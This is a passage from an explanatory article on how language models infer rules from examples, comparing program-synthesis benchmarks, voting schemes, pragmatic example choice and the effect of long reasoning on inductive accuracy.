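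These are the shares of tasks on which every output was right:

| Tasks | Random program that fits | SYNTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Text editing, selected tasks | 66.6% | 93.3% |
| Text editing, all tasks | 72.7% | 82.5% |
| Python functions, selected tasks | 70.6% | 85.9% |
| Python functions, all tasks | 64.8% | 72.4% |

The larger gains don't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because they were measured only on tasks where the sampled programs included both right and wrong ones. On the other tasks, the programs were all right or all wrong, so SYNTRA could not improve the result by choosing among them.

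The second model supplies a judgment rather than a new fact. It helped with New Jersey because it had information that the wrong program left out. If asked whether 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 31 or 32, it would probably choose 32, for the same reason that most of the sampled programs double each number. Only an oracle with information about where the list came from can reliably correct that kind of error.

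### Names, inputs and restricted languages

Information other than terms can also rule out rivals. *CodeARC* gives each function in two versions, one with its original name, such as `is_palindrome`, and one with the name replaced by `solution`. The tasks are otherwise the same:

| Model | Solved with the name | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8% | 41.3% |
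| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.2% | 15.8% |

All 18 models in the test did better with the function's name. But the functions come from public benchmarks, so the name may have helped some models remember the code as well as narrow down the rule. The OEIS results don't allow a similar comparison, because researchers tested descriptions and bare terms on different sequences with different models.

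Showing a model the inputs that its program will have to handle, without the answers, can also help. When Lee and colleagues added four such inputs to the prompts for text-editing tasks, the accuracy of a randomly chosen program that fit the examples rose from 72.7% to 80.4%. On Python tasks with 50 inputs, accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 63.5%, and with a different way of sampling programs it fell more, from 56.9% to 49.3%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the long prompts overwhelmed the model. The Python prompts also included a description of the task, so the inputs may have added less information.

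Even knowing the position of a sequence's first term can help, as it would have with Bartsch and colleagues' list 7, 11, 15.

A restricted language removes rules before the search begins. *Recursive Program Synthesis from Sketches and Mixed-Quantifier Properties* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2026) describes Cataclyst, a tool that takes a partly written program, a list of expressions that may fill its gaps and the properties that the finished program must have. Cataclyst tries candidates, looks for counterexamples and uses each one to rule out other candidates that would fail for the same reason. It solved 59 of 60 benchmark problems. The researchers have proofs that all 59 programs satisfy their properties, and 39 of those proofs were produced automatically.

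Their running example shows how much the language can decide. The task is a function that inserts a number into a list. The property is that nothing already in the list disappears, and the one test is that inserting 3 into 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. Cataclyst's program adds the new number at the end. A program that inserts the number in sorted order would also have the property and pass the test, but would give a different result when inserting 2 into 1, 3:

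| Task | Add at the end | Insert in order |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 3 into 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Insert 2 into 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |

The expressions allowed in this example can't compare two numbers, so Cataclyst could never produce the second program. This helps if the user wants to add numbers at the end, but if the user wants a sorted list, the program is wrong even though the proof is still valid. The same trade-off applies to sequences. A small language excludes many rival rules but may also exclude the right one. For example, d'Ascoli and colleagues' language excludes the primes.

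### Choosing among programs that fit

When nobody can provide more information, the only option left is to choose better among the candidate programs. One way is to prefer smaller programs, which worked better than preferring faster ones in the OEIS searches. It is less reliable for short lists, where a lookup table can be shorter than a program that computes the pattern.

Another approach is to hide some of the known terms while the model writes its program. Given ten terms of the circle problem, a system could show the model the first eight and use the last two as a check. A table of the first eight terms would fail, as would any other program that depends on having seen the values it must produce. Passing this check is therefore more meaningful than fitting terms that were in the prompt.

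Hiding terms doesn't add evidence, though. Two programs that both produce all ten terms fit the evidence equally well, whichever terms the model saw while writing them. Hiding terms can even do harm when the list is short. If the model sees only 1, 2, 4, 8, it may write a program for R_3, which gives 15 next. The check would reject that program but wouldn't supply a better one.

A third method is to run the candidate programs on new inputs, group those that give the same outputs and return a program from the largest group. This relies on the idea that correct programs must agree, while incorrect ones can differ in many ways. Chan and Cotterell use the same kind of grouping and note that AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming competitions, and the later CodeT chose their answers this way.

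A comparison by Lee and colleagues gives some support to this idea. On the selected text-editing tasks, a program picked at random from those that fit the examples was right 66.6% of the time. When they first grouped programs with identical outputs and then picked a group at random, the choice was right only 37.6% of the time. The right behavior therefore tended to be shared by more programs than a typical wrong one, so a group's size gave some indication of whether it was right. But on a one-dimensional version of ARC, only 24.0% of randomly chosen fitting programs were right, even though every selected task had at least one correct candidate.

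The largest group can be wrong because the model has a strong preference for the wrong rule. Suppose every sampled program follows one of two rules, and the system returns the rule that most of the samples follow. These are the chances that it returns the right one:

| Chance that one sample is right | 1 sample | 11 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

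Taking more samples makes the choice of rule more consistent, whichever rule the model produces most often. If that rule is doubling, the system will return doubling almost every time, including for the circle.

The inputs used for grouping can also make a vote pick a wrong rule, because two wrong rules may agree on those inputs. Suppose R_4 is the correct rule for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and that 40 of 100 candidates compute R_4, 35 compute doubling and 25 compute R_5. Grouping by the sixth term puts doubling and R_5 together in a group of 60, which outvotes R_4. Grouping by the seventh term separates all three rules, and R_4 has the largest group.

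Chan and Cotterell found that all six models were overconfident. The largest group at the start was correct far less often than its share of the weight implied. They add that the functions in *CodeARC* may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the models might look better calibrated on rules that people choose to teach.

### Learning from the choice of examples

People usually pick examples to make a rule clear. Someone teaching the circle regions would be unlikely to stop at 16, because the next term, 31, rules out doubling. If the examples do stop at 16, a learner can treat that as evidence against the circle regions. This is called pragmatic inference, after pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

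In Bayes's formula, the probability of seeing the terms is then no longer 1 for every rule that fits. Suppose people teaching doubling stop after five terms half the time, but people teaching the circle regions do so only a tenth of the time. A list that ends at 16 then multiplies the odds in favor of doubling by five, so odds of 100 to 1 become 500 to 1.

In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu and colleagues (2020) built a synthesizer that takes into account why a user chose particular examples. People in a study communicated grid patterns through examples more effectively with this synthesizer than with one that only checked which programs fit. Calculating how a user would choose among all possible examples takes a lot of computation, so in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2024) had models generate informative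 examples for each other and trained on the results. For regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, this worked about as well as training on examples chosen by people.

The method depends on a teacher choosing examples that help the learner. If a test cuts every OEIS sequence after 15 terms, the cutoff carries no information about the rule. A puzzle-setter who wants to mislead people would show 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and stop there because the next term is 31. A learner that expects a helpful teacher would then become more confident in the wrong answer, 32.

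### Proposing a rule and revising it

A model can also test its rule on the examples and revise it. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had language models propose several rules in words, turned the rules into programs and ran them on the examples. They then showed the model where the best rule had failed, and the model revised it. This improved results on several kinds of task. But the models often failed to apply their own rules without an interpreter to run them, and small changes to the examples could make them much worse at finding the rule.

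Feedback from the shown terms stops being useful once a rule fits them. If a model first proposes adding 2 to each term of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the errors can lead it to try doubling instead. Doubling fits all five terms, so nothing prompts the model to consider the circle-division rule. Revision helps a model that is struggling to find any rule that fits, but to correct a wrong rule that already fits, the model needs a new term or a counterexample, as in *CodeARC*, where success rates rose as models were allowed more submissions.

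### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them room to propose and reject rules on their own. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether this helps. They gave eight models records of games based on chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and asked for the rules behind them. Some rules were standard, and the researchers had invented others, such as one that lets a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

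Most models identified more than 90% of the standard rules, but the four reasoning models did worse than the other four on the special rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored between 55% and 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

Jin and colleagues sorted 1,109 of DeepSeek-R1's failures in chess by the mistakes in its written reasoning. In 47% of them, the model used arithmetic inappropriately, for example by treating the pieces as numbers. In another 22%, it generalized from too few examples without checking the result, and in 17% it invented a rule that nothing in the record supported. Later steps tended to build on these mistakes.

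The most common failure here may matter less for number sequences, since arithmetic is usually appropriate for them. The problem with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is closer to generalizing from too few examples.

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each step moves the answer part of the way towards the truth and adds some random error. They conclude that the total error first falls and then rises, so there is a best length for the reasoning. But random error alone doesn't produce this pattern. If the steps are independent and equally good on average, the expected squared error after each step is a times the previous error plus b, for fixed a and b. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, an error of 10 becomes 6, then 4, then 3, and keeps falling towards 2. Other values can make the error rise from the start, but none make it fall and then rise. A best length therefore requires later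 steps to be worse than earlier ones, which the model doesn't explain.

Guiding the reasoning worked better than leaving it open-ended. Jin and colleagues gave the models a fixed order of steps, worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With this guidance, accuracy on three special rules in chess and dice rose by 20% to 40%.

The comparison between the two groups of models has at least two weaknesses. The version of DeepSeek-R1 in the study had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3, so the difference between their results may reflect size as much as reasoning. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, also judged whether each stated rule was correct.

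The results in *CodeARC* suggest the opposite. The three best of its 18 models, o3-mini, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, are all reasoning models. Each solved more than 40% of the problems without function names, while no other model solved more than 34%. But a fourth reasoning model, QwQ-32B, solved only 15.4%, about the same as the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In *CodeARC*, models can ask for more examples and test their code against a counterexample, which may stop an early mistake from spreading.

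Neither result is strong evidence about the newest models, since o3, one of the reasoning models in the game study, did far worse on ARC-AGI-2 than the best models of 2026. Longer reasoning may still lead a model to a convincing wrong rule, but the 2025 results don't reliably show how large the effect is now.

### Returning more than one answer

A system doesn't have to hide the ambiguity by returning a single program. It can keep several programs that fit and report every value they give:

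```python
def possible_values(n, programs):
    return {f(n) for f in programs}
```

With doubling, R_4 and R_5, this returns only 16 at position 5, but 31 and 32 at position 6, and 57, 63 and 64 at position 7. The user can rely on the answer where the programs agree and knows to ask for help where they don't. Lee and colleagues suggest that SYNTRA could similarly keep its candidates and ask the user when they disagree on a new input.

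This warning depends on which programs are sampled. If every sampled program doubles, the system will report only 32 and give no sign of ambiguity. The system can also warn too often, because there is always some unlikely program that gives a different value. A useful report therefore needs to include the probability of each value, but the overconfidence that Chan and Cotterell measured shows that a model's own probabilities can be misleading.

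The token probabilities in Bartsch and colleagues' tests are some evidence that models represent the alternatives even when they give only one answer. But the tests don't show whether a model would warn a user who only asked for the next term.

Sampling the same model repeatedly can't show whether a list of examples is ambiguous. A hundred identical answers show that the model strongly prefers one rule, but another plausible rule may still fit the list. For 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, a better test would be to ask the model for a second rule that fits and the first position where the two rules differ. An interpreter can check that the second rule fits and that the position is correct. The term at that position is the next one to ask for.
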